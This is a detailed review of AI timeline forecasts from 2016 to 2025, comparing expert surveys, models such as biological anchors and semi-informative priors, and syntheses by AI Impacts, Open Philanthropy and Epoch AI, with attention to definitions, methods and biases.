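# Reviews and syntheses of the evidence on when transformative AI will arrive, 2016 to 2025

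## What is being forecast, and what evidence a review can draw on

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level, given as a date or as probabilities by year. Surveys, mathematical models and individual forecasters have produced many timelines since the mid-2010s. A smaller number of reviews, or syntheses, collect these forecasts and summarize what they show together, sometimes by combining them into one number.

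The reviews exist because the forecasts are hard to compare. In any year since 2016, dozens of forecasts were available, and they disagreed by decades or centuries. A 2023 literature review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, compared ten whose median dates ranged from 2039 to after the year 3000. Some of that spread was real disagreement, some came from method, and some arose because the forecasts were about different events, such as a machine passing a hard conversation test, machines being able to do everyone's job, or a new era of economic growth.

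### The milestones

The broadest target is transformative AI, a term from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it two definitions. The rough one covers any AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the more detailed one, any of three things would count:

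- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology, which then drives such a transition;
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages;
- an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition itself.

Karnofsky admits that neither definition strictly implies the other. Both can include a system that lacks many human abilities, if those it has are enough to change the world.

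Readers tended to picture a smaller change than the term was meant to describe. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death or either world war. He added that AI might settle the outcome some time before the effects appear, much as the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been all but certain by 1810. A date for transformative AI can therefore precede the upheaval itself. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the same grantmaker, told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she took the term to mean growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and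 a half years instead of every twenty-five.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, defined it as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They started from a looser definition in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only that a machine carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Karnofsky's post, published the same week in May 2016 that the new survey opened, still used the older definition. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence", which it defined as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Other things being equal, a looser definition should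 produce an earlier date, so a reader who compares HLMI forecasts across surveys without checking the wording may mistake the effect of a different definition for a change in researchers' views.

Full automation of labour, which the AI Impacts surveys also cover, is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Like HLMI, it concerns what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found a 50% date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation in the same survey. The dates ought to be close together, since occupations consist of tasks, and the researchers do not know why they are so far apart.

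Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no standard definition. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as software that can match every human at nearly all cognitive tasks without costing more. The forecasting team Samotsvety forecast the arrival of a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. In an adversarial Turing test, the judge tries to expose the machine through conversation.

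One forecaster can consistently hold different dates for these milestones. Suppose she expects AI to take over scientific research in 2035, software to match people at all desk work in 2040, and cheap, dexterous robots to arrive in 2060. If she thinks automating research would remake the economy by itself, her date is 2035 for transformative AI, 2040 for AGI in Davidson's sense, and 2060 for HLMI. Her date for full automation of labour should also be 2060, though the survey results suggest she might well name a later year if asked about occupations. Actual forecasters also separate milestones. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, an assessment of a well-known scenario of fast AI progress, Eli Lifland put his median for the full automation of coding in the early 2030s and allowed about two more years to reach superintelligence.

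### Reading a timeline

Most careful forecasts are curves that show, for each future year, the cumulative probability that the milestone has arrived by then. Cotra's 2020 model, for example, gives transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median date is the year the curve crosses 50%, here 2052, and the 10% date is the year it crosses 10%, here 2031. There is no 90% date before 2100, because the remaining 22% of the probability is on later dates or "never".

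A median forecast is the date that the forecaster thinks arrival is equally likely to fall before or after, but the chance of arrival in that particular year may be only a few per cent. The median also doesn't show how likely an early arrival is, which matters most to anyone deciding what to do now. In the table compiled by Epoch AI, the 2022 AI Impacts survey and a model of when scientists could emulate a whole human brain have similar medians, 2059 and 2064, but the survey reaches a 10% probability in 2029 and the model in 2047.

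Few people draw a whole probability curve. Survey respondents typically give three points, and the analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers and average the fitted curves. Because this distribution has only two adjustable parameters, it will usually miss some of the three points slightly, and its shape between and beyond them is an assumption. How the survey asks for the points matters even more. Some respondents name the years by which they think the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others give probabilities for fixed years. The two formats are logically equivalent, but in the 2023 survey Grace and colleagues got a median of 17 years to HLMI from the first and 34 years from the second. They averaged the two because they had no evidence about which is more accurate. Respondents were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so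 the resulting date does not account for possible wars and collapses.

### Three kinds of source

Expert surveys have the advantage of drawing on many people. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. But its authors concede that knowing how to build AI is a different skill from forecasting it, and Karnofsky suspected that many survey respondents answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts.

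A model-based forecast calculates a date from stated assumptions, so a critic can change one input and see how far the date moves. Some models take an inside view, working from the details of AI progress, such as computing power and algorithms, while others take an outside view, working from base rates and long-run history. The choice has a large effect. In the 2023 collection, both inside-view models had medians before 2070, and all three outside-view models had medians after 2100.

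Judgement-based forecasts come from people who weigh everything they know rather than relying on a single model. Sources include Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions; Samotsvety, a group whose members have strong forecasting records; and individuals. Cotra, for example, published a personal median of 2040 in 2022, twelve years earlier than her model's. Epoch AI also classes surveys as judgement, which is reasonable, since a survey collects many quick judgements. Forecasters read models and surveys before they settle on a date, so a review that counts models, surveys and judgement-based forecasts can count some of the same evidence more than once.

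### Biological anchors and semi-informative priors

Two models, both written at Open Philanthropy, recur in the later reviews. Cotra's, known as biological anchors, estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take to train one transformative AI model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that many. It starts from the computing power of the human brain, with a central estimate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. From this Cotra derived six estimates of the training requirement, called anchors, and gave each a weight; Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022) sets them out. Three of them assume a neural network of roughly the brain's power and differ only in "horizon length", which is how long the AI must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A longer horizon means that each round of feedback requires more computation. To project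 what developers can afford, Cotra assumes that the computation algorithms need halves every two to three years, that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and that spending grows until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is, in effect, the weighted share of the estimates that have become affordable by then, which yields the 8%, 47% and 78% quoted above.

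| Anchor | What it assumes training must match | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
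| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | All six anchors are far too low | – | 10% |

Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part, and that the computation estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) also warned that the numbers were still in flux and did not yet represent her employer's institutional view. The forecast failed on a different input, the growth of computation effectively available for training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), this grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had assumed 3.6-fold. Most of the error lay in the rate at which algorithms improved, which was the component Cotra had researched least. A date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

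Davidson's semi-informative priors model ignores how AI works and estimates the chance of AGI only from how long and how hard researchers have tried without success. It begins with Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success on the next attempt, after *n* failures in a row, is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as one failed attempt gives 1/66 for the next year. The chance of sixteen further failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. Davidson rejects that figure because the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. He replaces the 50% with 1/300, chosen by looking at other ambitious technologies. The chance for the next year becomes 1/(300 + 64), and the chance by 2036 falls to 4%. Counting attempts by researchers' working years or by computation, both of which are growing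 fast, raises the chance by 2036 to 8% or 15% respectively. A weighted mixture of the three, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, gives his central result of 8% by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

Cotra's model gives a 78% probability of arrival by 2100, and Davidson's gives 20%. Their targets differ slightly, but most of the gap comes from the evidence each model uses. Davidson offered his figure as a starting point for people to update with what they know about AI itself, but a reviewer who averages it with Cotra's treats it as a competing estimate.

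### The four steps of a review

Every review makes the same four decisions, stated or not. The first is which sources to include. Epoch AI included only forecasts that came with a detailed explanation and could be turned into probabilities, which excluded Daniel Kokotajlo's less fully explained forecast. Such a rule favours people who write long reports, even though it sounds neutral.

Next, the reviewer has to make the definitions comparable. One way is to reason from a stricter definition to a looser one. If HLMI would almost certainly be transformative, then a survey's HLMI date is a latest plausible date for transformative AI, as Karnofsky roughly argued in 2016. Another way is to put transformative AI and AGI in the same column and add a warning, as Epoch AI did. The first method is logically sounder, though the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour shows that survey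 answers are not always logically consistent.

Reviews also weight the evidence they collect. Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how far they trusted each forecast and published every answer. Karnofsky gave most weight to long conversations with a few technical advisers, which readers could not inspect. A review that only lists forecasts in effect weights them equally, since readers will tend to count each entry once.

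A review's last step is to state its result, and the form of that result affects what people remember. Karnofsky's headline result in 2016 was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In 2021 he put the probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI published two weighted averages, one of model-based forecasts and one of judgement-based forecasts. Other reviewers have preferred to give a range.

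| Review | Year | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | From the mid-2010s | Lists of surveys, predictions and analyses |
| Karnofsky, drawing on reviews by Luke Muehlhauser (Open Philanthropy) | 2016 | Minimum probability within 20 years |
| Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy) | 2021 | Probabilities for three dates |
| Epoch AI | 2023 | Two weighted averages |
| Narrative reviews, several authors | 2023–2025 | Range of dates |
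| Academic and policy researchers | Up to 2025 | Summaries of published forecasts |
| Governments and international bodies | Up to 2025 | Summaries for policymakers |

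## AI Impacts' lists of surveys, predictions and analyses

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has collected other people's AI timelines on a public website since late 2014. It keeps them in a table of surveys, a database of individual predictions, and a list of written analyses, and a summary page draws on all three. AI Impacts has never merged them into a single date, so readers who want one have to decide how much weight to give each entry.

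### The survey table

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) covers the 20 surveys the organization's staff know of, from 1972 to 2023. A survey qualifies if it asked about the timing of something like human-level AI. The list sets no minimum for sample size, expertise or response rate, so it includes one blogger's poll of his readers as well as surveys of published researchers.

In the condensed version below, the last column gives the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI. An asterisk marks surveys that asked for a prediction without a probability. Where only part of the sample answered the question about human-level AI, the number who did is in brackets.

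| Year | Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie: computer scientists | 67 | – | 2022* |
| 2005 | Bainbridge: technology experts | 26 | – | 2085* |
| 2006 | AI@50 conference | – | – | After 2056* |
| 2007 | Klein: readers of a blog | 888 | – | 2030–2050* |
| 2009 | AGI-09 conference | 21 | – | 2040 |
| 2011 | AGI-11 conference | 60 | – | – |
| 2011 | Winter Intelligence conference | 35 | 41% | 2050 |
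| 2011–12 | Kruel: interviews with researchers | 37 | – | 2035 |
| 2012 | AGI-12 conference | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| 2012 | Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| 2012–17 | Hanson: experienced AI researchers | About 15 | – | – |
| 2013 | The 100 most cited AI scientists | 29 | 29% | 2040 |
| 2013 | Greek Association for AI | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 (259) | 21% | 2061 |
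| 2016 | Etzioni | 80 | 41% | – |
| 2017 | Walsh: AI experts; roboticists; non-experts | 849 | – | 2061; 2065; 2039 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher: AI conference participants | 164 | – | 2074 |
| 2019 | GovAI: machine-learning researchers | 524 (296) | 20% | 2059 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 (461) | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 (1,714) | 15% | 2047 |

AI Impacts' respondents column counts everyone who took the 2016 survey, but only those who answered the HLMI question in 2022 and 2023. If all survey takers are counted, AI Impacts' three surveys account for more than half of the people in the table. Pooling the table by respondent therefore gives mostly AI Impacts' own data, while counting each survey once gives Kruel's 37 interviews the same weight as a survey of 2,778 researchers.

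The surveys also asked about different things, and the differences are larger than AI Impacts' phrase "slightly different meanings" of human-level AI suggests. The AGI-09 figure is for passing the Turing test, which some people take to require only an ordinary conversation. Bainbridge asked when the computing power and knowledge would exist to build machines equivalent to the human brain. The answer options can also affect the results. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh offered a fixed set of dates with nothing between 2050 and 2075, so his experts' medians of 2061 and 2065 come from interpolating between those two.

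The table is more reliable than the text above it. In the text, AI Impacts writes that since 2016, median dates for a 10% chance have all been in the 2030s, except for one in 2046. But the table's rows for 2022 and 2023 list 2029 and 2027.

### The surveys AI Impacts runs

AI Impacts compiles the surveys and also runs the largest of them. According to its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran its first survey with three outside collaborators. They contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences. This was a random half of the total, because another survey team took the other half. In October 2023 it added four more venues and found 20,066 email addresses, of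 which 18,459 worked.

The response rate fell from 21% to 17% and then 15% over successive surveys, even though the 2023 team paid people to take part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the team offered $50 to 1,003 researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. In the invitations, the team described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on when human-level AI would arrive.

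A low response rate biases a survey only if those who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace and colleagues checked for this in the 2023 survey by looking up public information on samples of both groups. The proportion of people working in industry was 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Researchers in Asia were somewhat under-represented. This may make the combined date slightly later, since respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts probably did not dominate the sample, but most of the forecasts came from people who had not studied the question closely.

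To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labour. In both questions, the team asked people to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. For full automation of labour it was 2138, 2164 and 2116, at least 69 years later each time.

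The questions differed in two other ways that might explain part of the gap. First, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference seems too small to account for seven decades, unless respondents expect enormous disruption. Second, before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. This explanation is more plausible, but nobody has tested it by asking about HLMI after the same warm-up questions. Different people answered the two main questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates.

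The choice between HLMI and full-automation dates makes a large difference to any review that cites these surveys, but AI Impacts' table contains only the HLMI dates. For example, it lists 2047 for one survey but omits the same survey's date for full automation, 2116. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, acknowledged that her headline figure "biasedly" left out the answers on full automation.

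### The database of predictions

The second collection began with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, then known as the Singularity Institute. According to *AI timeline prediction data*, the post that released the material, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered it, and the institute and Luke Muehlhauser commissioned and paid for it. In 2015 AI Impacts extended the collection to every public prediction of human-level AI it knew of, including individual survey responses.

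This produced a database of about 1,300 predictions, but AI Impacts (2015) reports on its summary page that 888 of them come from a single informal online poll. Klein's 2007 survey had that number of respondents, and AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) describes it as "a guy with a blog" polling his readers. About 347 predictions come from other surveys, and only 65 come from sources other than surveys.

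| Origin | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Klein's online poll | 888 | 68% |
| Nine other surveys | About 347 | 27% |
| Individual public statements | 65 | 5% |

Any average over the whole database would mostly describe the views of Klein's readers. If all 65 public statements had named dates 50 years later, the mean would rise by only two and a half years (50 × 0.05). The median would fall within the middle half of Klein's blog poll whatever the surveyed researchers and public forecasters predicted. It lies at about the 650th of the 1,300 predictions in order of date. If all 412 predictions from other sources were later than every one in Klein's poll, the median would be the 650th of the poll's 888 answers, at the 73rd percentile. If they were all earlier, it would be the poll's 238th answer, at the 27th percentile.

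AI Impacts avoids this by analysing the 65 statements separately. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains that staff cut the list from 95 by removing duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's view, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. They also added some predictions that the original list had missed.

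The 65 statements have no single obvious average, because few people state a median date. If someone said that AI would not be here by 2080, AI Impacts recorded 2080 as a year when AI was less likely than not to exist. If someone said that AI would obviously exist before 3000, it recorded 3000 as a year when AI was more likely than not to exist, though the speaker probably expected it much sooner. The median is 2033 for the first kind of date and 2037 for the second. The mean is 2067 for both, because a few extreme predictions raise it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed the original data, had instead estimated a median date for each speaker. Their method gives a median of 2030 and a mean of 2046 for the edited set. AI Impacts' summary page gives 2042, the median for statements made since 2000.

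### The list of analyses

An entry in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) must make a claim about when human-level AI will exist and support it with substantial reasoning. AI Impacts calls this "a fairly low bar". The list excludes arguments that AI is impossible, so it omits the most sceptical views. Surveys can include those views. When respondents in 2023 answered "never", the analysts recorded this as 100 million years. AI Impacts applies the requirement for a date loosely. The list includes a 2013 essay in which Muehlhauser argues mainly for uncertainty, and an article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that disputes someone else's date.

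According to AI Impacts' short descriptions, 12 of the 24 entries extrapolate trends in computing hardware, alone or alongside other arguments. They range from one by the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1978 to Cotra's biological anchors in 2020. Two more, by the statistician I. J. Good in 1970 and Kokotajlo in 2021, depend on when enough computing power will be available. The other ten rely on expert surveys, statistical models such as Davidson's, or judgements about the state of research.

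Most of the hardware arguments have the same form, so a dozen of them provide much less evidence than a dozen independent arguments would. The author estimates the computing power of a human brain, works out when comparable hardware will be available, and adds an allowance for software. Much of the disagreement is about that allowance. Moravec expected suitable hardware in about ten years and thought intelligent machines would begin to appear then if software kept pace. David Waltz, writing in 1988, expected the hardware in 2017 and allowed another 20 years for software. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thought software had an even chance of following within a decade of sufficient hardware, and so reached a 50% chance by 2040.

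### The summary page

On its summary page, AI Impacts reports that recent surveys have medians in the 2050s, prediction markets and forecasting sites have medians in the 2030s, and individual analyses vary widely. It does not weight these sources or combine them into a single date. It reports medians by group for the 2015 database and says that it "did not attempt to adjust these figures for biases".

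This is a defensible choice, because an average would depend heavily on one blog poll or on the wording of one question. But it leaves readers with a gap of about 20 years between surveys and forecasting sites, and little help in choosing between them. AI Impacts does warn that a prediction market cannot reward a correct forecast if the event prevents the payout, as human extinction would. It also expects surveys, and people who work further from AGI, to be more accurate than other sources.

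The pages also date from different years.

| Page | First published | Last updated |
|---|---|---|
| Survey table | 10 January 2015 | 9 January 2024 |
| Database of predictions | 20 May 2015 | 10 December 2020 |
| List of analyses | 22 January 2015 | 2 November 2022 |
| Summary page | 5 June 2015 | 8 May 2023 |
| Guide to the collections | 7 April 2017 | 7 October 2017 |
| 2016 survey | 14 December 2016 | 26 March 2021 |
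| 2023 survey | 17 August 2023 | 29 January 2024 |

AI Impacts last revised the summary five months before its own 2023 survey, so the statement that recent surveys point to the 2050s was out of date by the end of 2023. Newer work is missing, such as the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

### Whether experts are too optimistic

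AI Impacts does not correct for bias, but it believes there is a large one. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's timeline as depending on their knowledge of AI and on a general optimism unrelated to that knowledge. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic are more likely to work on AGI in particular, so experts would give earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded when it made this argument were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, so the bias would affect almost any summary of them.

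The evidence comes from the public statements in the database. For those made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered two other explanations for the difference between the first two groups. AGI researchers might know something that others don't yet know, or they might underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people usually do. She compared the shapes of the groups' distributions and found all three explanations fit about equally well.

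AI Impacts nevertheless uses the gaps between groups' predictions to set an upper limit on the bias. If selection explained all of the difference, AGI researchers' predictions would be about two decades too early relative to other AI researchers', and theirs would be several decades too early relative to outsiders'. It therefore concludes that collected predictions are probably too early "by roughly decades".

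There is little evidence for this. The groups contain 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others, so the date of 2101 reflects the views of six people. AI Impacts' own survey table includes a much larger comparison with the opposite result, in which the 548 non-experts in Walsh's survey had a median of 2039, more than 20 years earlier than his AI experts. The table also doesn't show a consistent difference between AGI enthusiasts and other researchers, since the AGI-12 participants and the 100 most cited AI scientists both had medians of 2040. Selection bias probably exists, but these data don't show that it shifts the dates by decades. Correcting for it would also have moved the 2023 survey's date later, further from subsequent forecasts such as Metaculus's 2025 median of 2031.

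Other suspected biases look smaller. People may be more likely to publish striking predictions, but AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares statements with surveys and estimates that this moves the median by less than a decade. According to the "Maes–Garreau law", people predict that great technologies will arrive just before their own deaths. Older people should then predict shorter waits, but in the database the correlation between age and predicted waiting time is almost zero (−0.017). AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that AI forecasts are less reliable than many other kinds of forecast but may still be fairly informative.

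### Whether early forecasts were too optimistic

Some of AI's founders wrongly promised intelligent machines within a generation, and this is a common reason for dismissing AI timelines. Open Philanthropy, for example, cites Moravec's account that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. AI Impacts disputes that such views were typical, and its main evidence is the oldest survey in its table.

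AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, published by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher. Fewer than a third expected human-level intelligence within 20 years, almost a third expected it in 50 years, and the rest thought it would take longer. The median wait of 50 years was longer than in most surveys taken around 2010. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. That defence is weaker now, because the 50-year forecasts expired in 2022, which means at least half of the respondents' predictions were too early. Michie gave few details of how the poll was conducted.

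The database offers some support for both sides. All six of its predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (½ to the sixth power). Apart from those six, predictions from before and after 2000 imply similar waits. The most likely explanation is that the few people who made public forecasts in the early decades were unusually hopeful, while their colleagues were more cautious. But the similarity is not entirely reassuring, because forecasters who keep naming a date about 30 years away, whatever has happened in the meantime, may not be responding much to evidence.

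### Hanson's survey

From 2012 to 2017, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked people with at least 20 years in a subfield of AI what share of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time. He wanted to avoid asking them about the future. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the replies, many of which were between 5% and 10%. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Two researchers thought that constraint satisfaction, a type of logical problem-solving, had already passed human level.

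If a field has made 10% of the progress needed for human-level AI in 20 years, then at that rate it needs 200 years in total, leaving 180. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied this calculation to all of Hanson's usable replies and got a median date of 2392. The same calculation on answers to a similar question in the 2016 survey gave a median of 2056.

Experience explains part of that difference. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield implied a date of 2162, while the answers of those with less than ten years implied 2044. The experienced researchers were averaging over slow decades as well as recent fast ones, and 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress had sped up. A method that assumes a constant rate will give dates that are too late if progress keeps accelerating. Claire Cardie's answer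 for natural language processing, 20% of the way to human-level performance as of 2013, implies that the field will reach that level in about 2093. Grace and colleagues note that by 2024 AI had surpassed people on some tests of English understanding.

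## Open Philanthropy's first review, 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much staff time to spend on the risks of advanced AI, so it had to weigh forecasts that AI Impacts could simply list. Open Philanthropy's first review of timelines consists of two linked texts. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) assessed the published evidence, and he revised the page three times up to July 2016. Karnofsky drew on that page in his background post of May 2016, where he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. However, he relied less on the published evidence than on private conversations with three AI researchers who were also his friends.

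### Muehlhauser's filter

Muehlhauser had followed the field since 2011 and believed he already knew where to find the best recent work, much of which came from AI Impacts, so he did not do a literature search. He added an assessment of how strong each kind of evidence was, and judged most of it weak.

Muehlhauser began by tightening the definition of HLMI to a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list at least as well as the median worker, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Existing forecasts were rarely so exact, so he could not say how far they applied to his definition. Karnofsky's milestone, transformative AI, has a stricter cost limit, since AI that takes over most jobs must do so at roughly human cost. In the footnotes to his post, Karnofsky treats cost as a minor difference between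 the two milestones because computing tends to get cheaper. But at Muehlhauser's limit the difference is large. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra later assumed, a machine that costs 10,000 times as much as a worker would take about 33 years to match human wages through cheaper hardware alone.

Muehlhauser faulted most surveys for one of three reasons: most participants were not AI scientists, the participants were mainly researchers and enthusiasts of human-level AI, or the organisers had no objective rule for choosing them. Only a poll of the 100 most cited living AI scientists had none of these problems.

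*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports this poll alongside three others from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom took the names from Microsoft Academic Search and counted citations from all years, so the group was older than the average academic. Twenty-nine of the 100 replied. Their median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 2024, 2050 and 2070, and their mean dates were 2034, 2072 and 2168.

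The means are later because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none before 2012. A single extreme answer can produce a gap of this size. If 28 people had answered 2050 and one had answered 2650, the mean would be 2071 and the standard deviation about 110 years, almost exactly the published figures for the 50% date. The medians are a better summary, but they omit the people who ticked "never". Across all four polls, only seven of the 170 respondents did so for the 50% date, but 28 did for the 90% date, so the published 90% dates are too early as a summary of everyone's views.

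Muehlhauser's rule is sensible, but it concerns who received the questionnaire, not how many people returned it. Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics had chosen not to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, told them that he would not answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom therefore pressed 17 randomly chosen non-respondents from the group of most cited scientists to reply. Two did, and they gave earlier dates than the rest of the group. Muehlhauser counts this as slight evidence against the worry, and two replies can't provide much more than that.

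The poll of the Greek Association for AI might also have met the rule, since the association accepts only published AI researchers. The poll's 26 respondents had a 50% date of 2050 too, so including them would have changed little. Muehlhauser wanted someone to repeat the survey of top scientists every three to five years, with up to 300 people and a better response rate.

### Two sets of dates for one survey

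Muehlhauser's median dates for the 29 scientists are correct and match Müller and Bostrom's paper. For the same group, AI Impacts' survey table lists 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the paper's medians for all 170 respondents.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI-12 and AGI Impacts conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
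| Greek Association for AI | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI scientists | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four groups | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| *AI Impacts' row for the 100 most cited* | 29 | 29% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Another part of the paper rules out a misprint there. Müller and Bostrom state how far the two late replies differed from the group's mean and from its median. Two numbers have the same mean and median, so both differences should lead to the same year. For the 50% date, both lead to 2025, which is 47 years before the mean of 2072 and 25 years before the median of 2050. Both also lead to 2015 for the 10% date and 2030 for the 90% date. With AI Impacts' medians, the two results would not match for any of the three dates.

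The error probably came from copying. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for its figures. In the book's 2016 printing, the correct dates for the most cited scientists are on the line above the combined dates, so someone may have copied the combined line twice. The AI Impacts page contains a similar mistake, giving the philosophy conference a response rate of 43% when 43 is the number of replies. An error in the book's first printing would explain the wrong dates equally well. The wrong dates had appeared by September 2014 in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a post for an online group that was reading the book, and they are still in the later version of the table on AI Impacts' wiki.

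The mistake affects the debate about optimistic experts. The most cited scientists' date for human-level AI was ten years later than the AGI conference participants' date, but AI Impacts' table makes the two look equally early. The other two groups' dates were eight and ten years later than the AGI participants'. The corrected dates fit AI Impacts' theory that people who work on AGI are unusually optimistic, though the gap is closer to one decade than to several. The AGI participants also supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which helps explain why the combined median is as early as 2040.

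### Hardware trends and individual forecasts

Muehlhauser was inclined to put "very little weight" on extrapolations of computing hardware, although he thought trend analysis usually beats expert judgement. He based the latter view on Mullins's 2012 study of thousands of past technology forecasts. The footnotes to Karnofsky's post add that, in the same study, trend analysis had no statistically better record after adjusting for the type of technology and the time frame. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser found it difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts, partly because many were too vague to judge.

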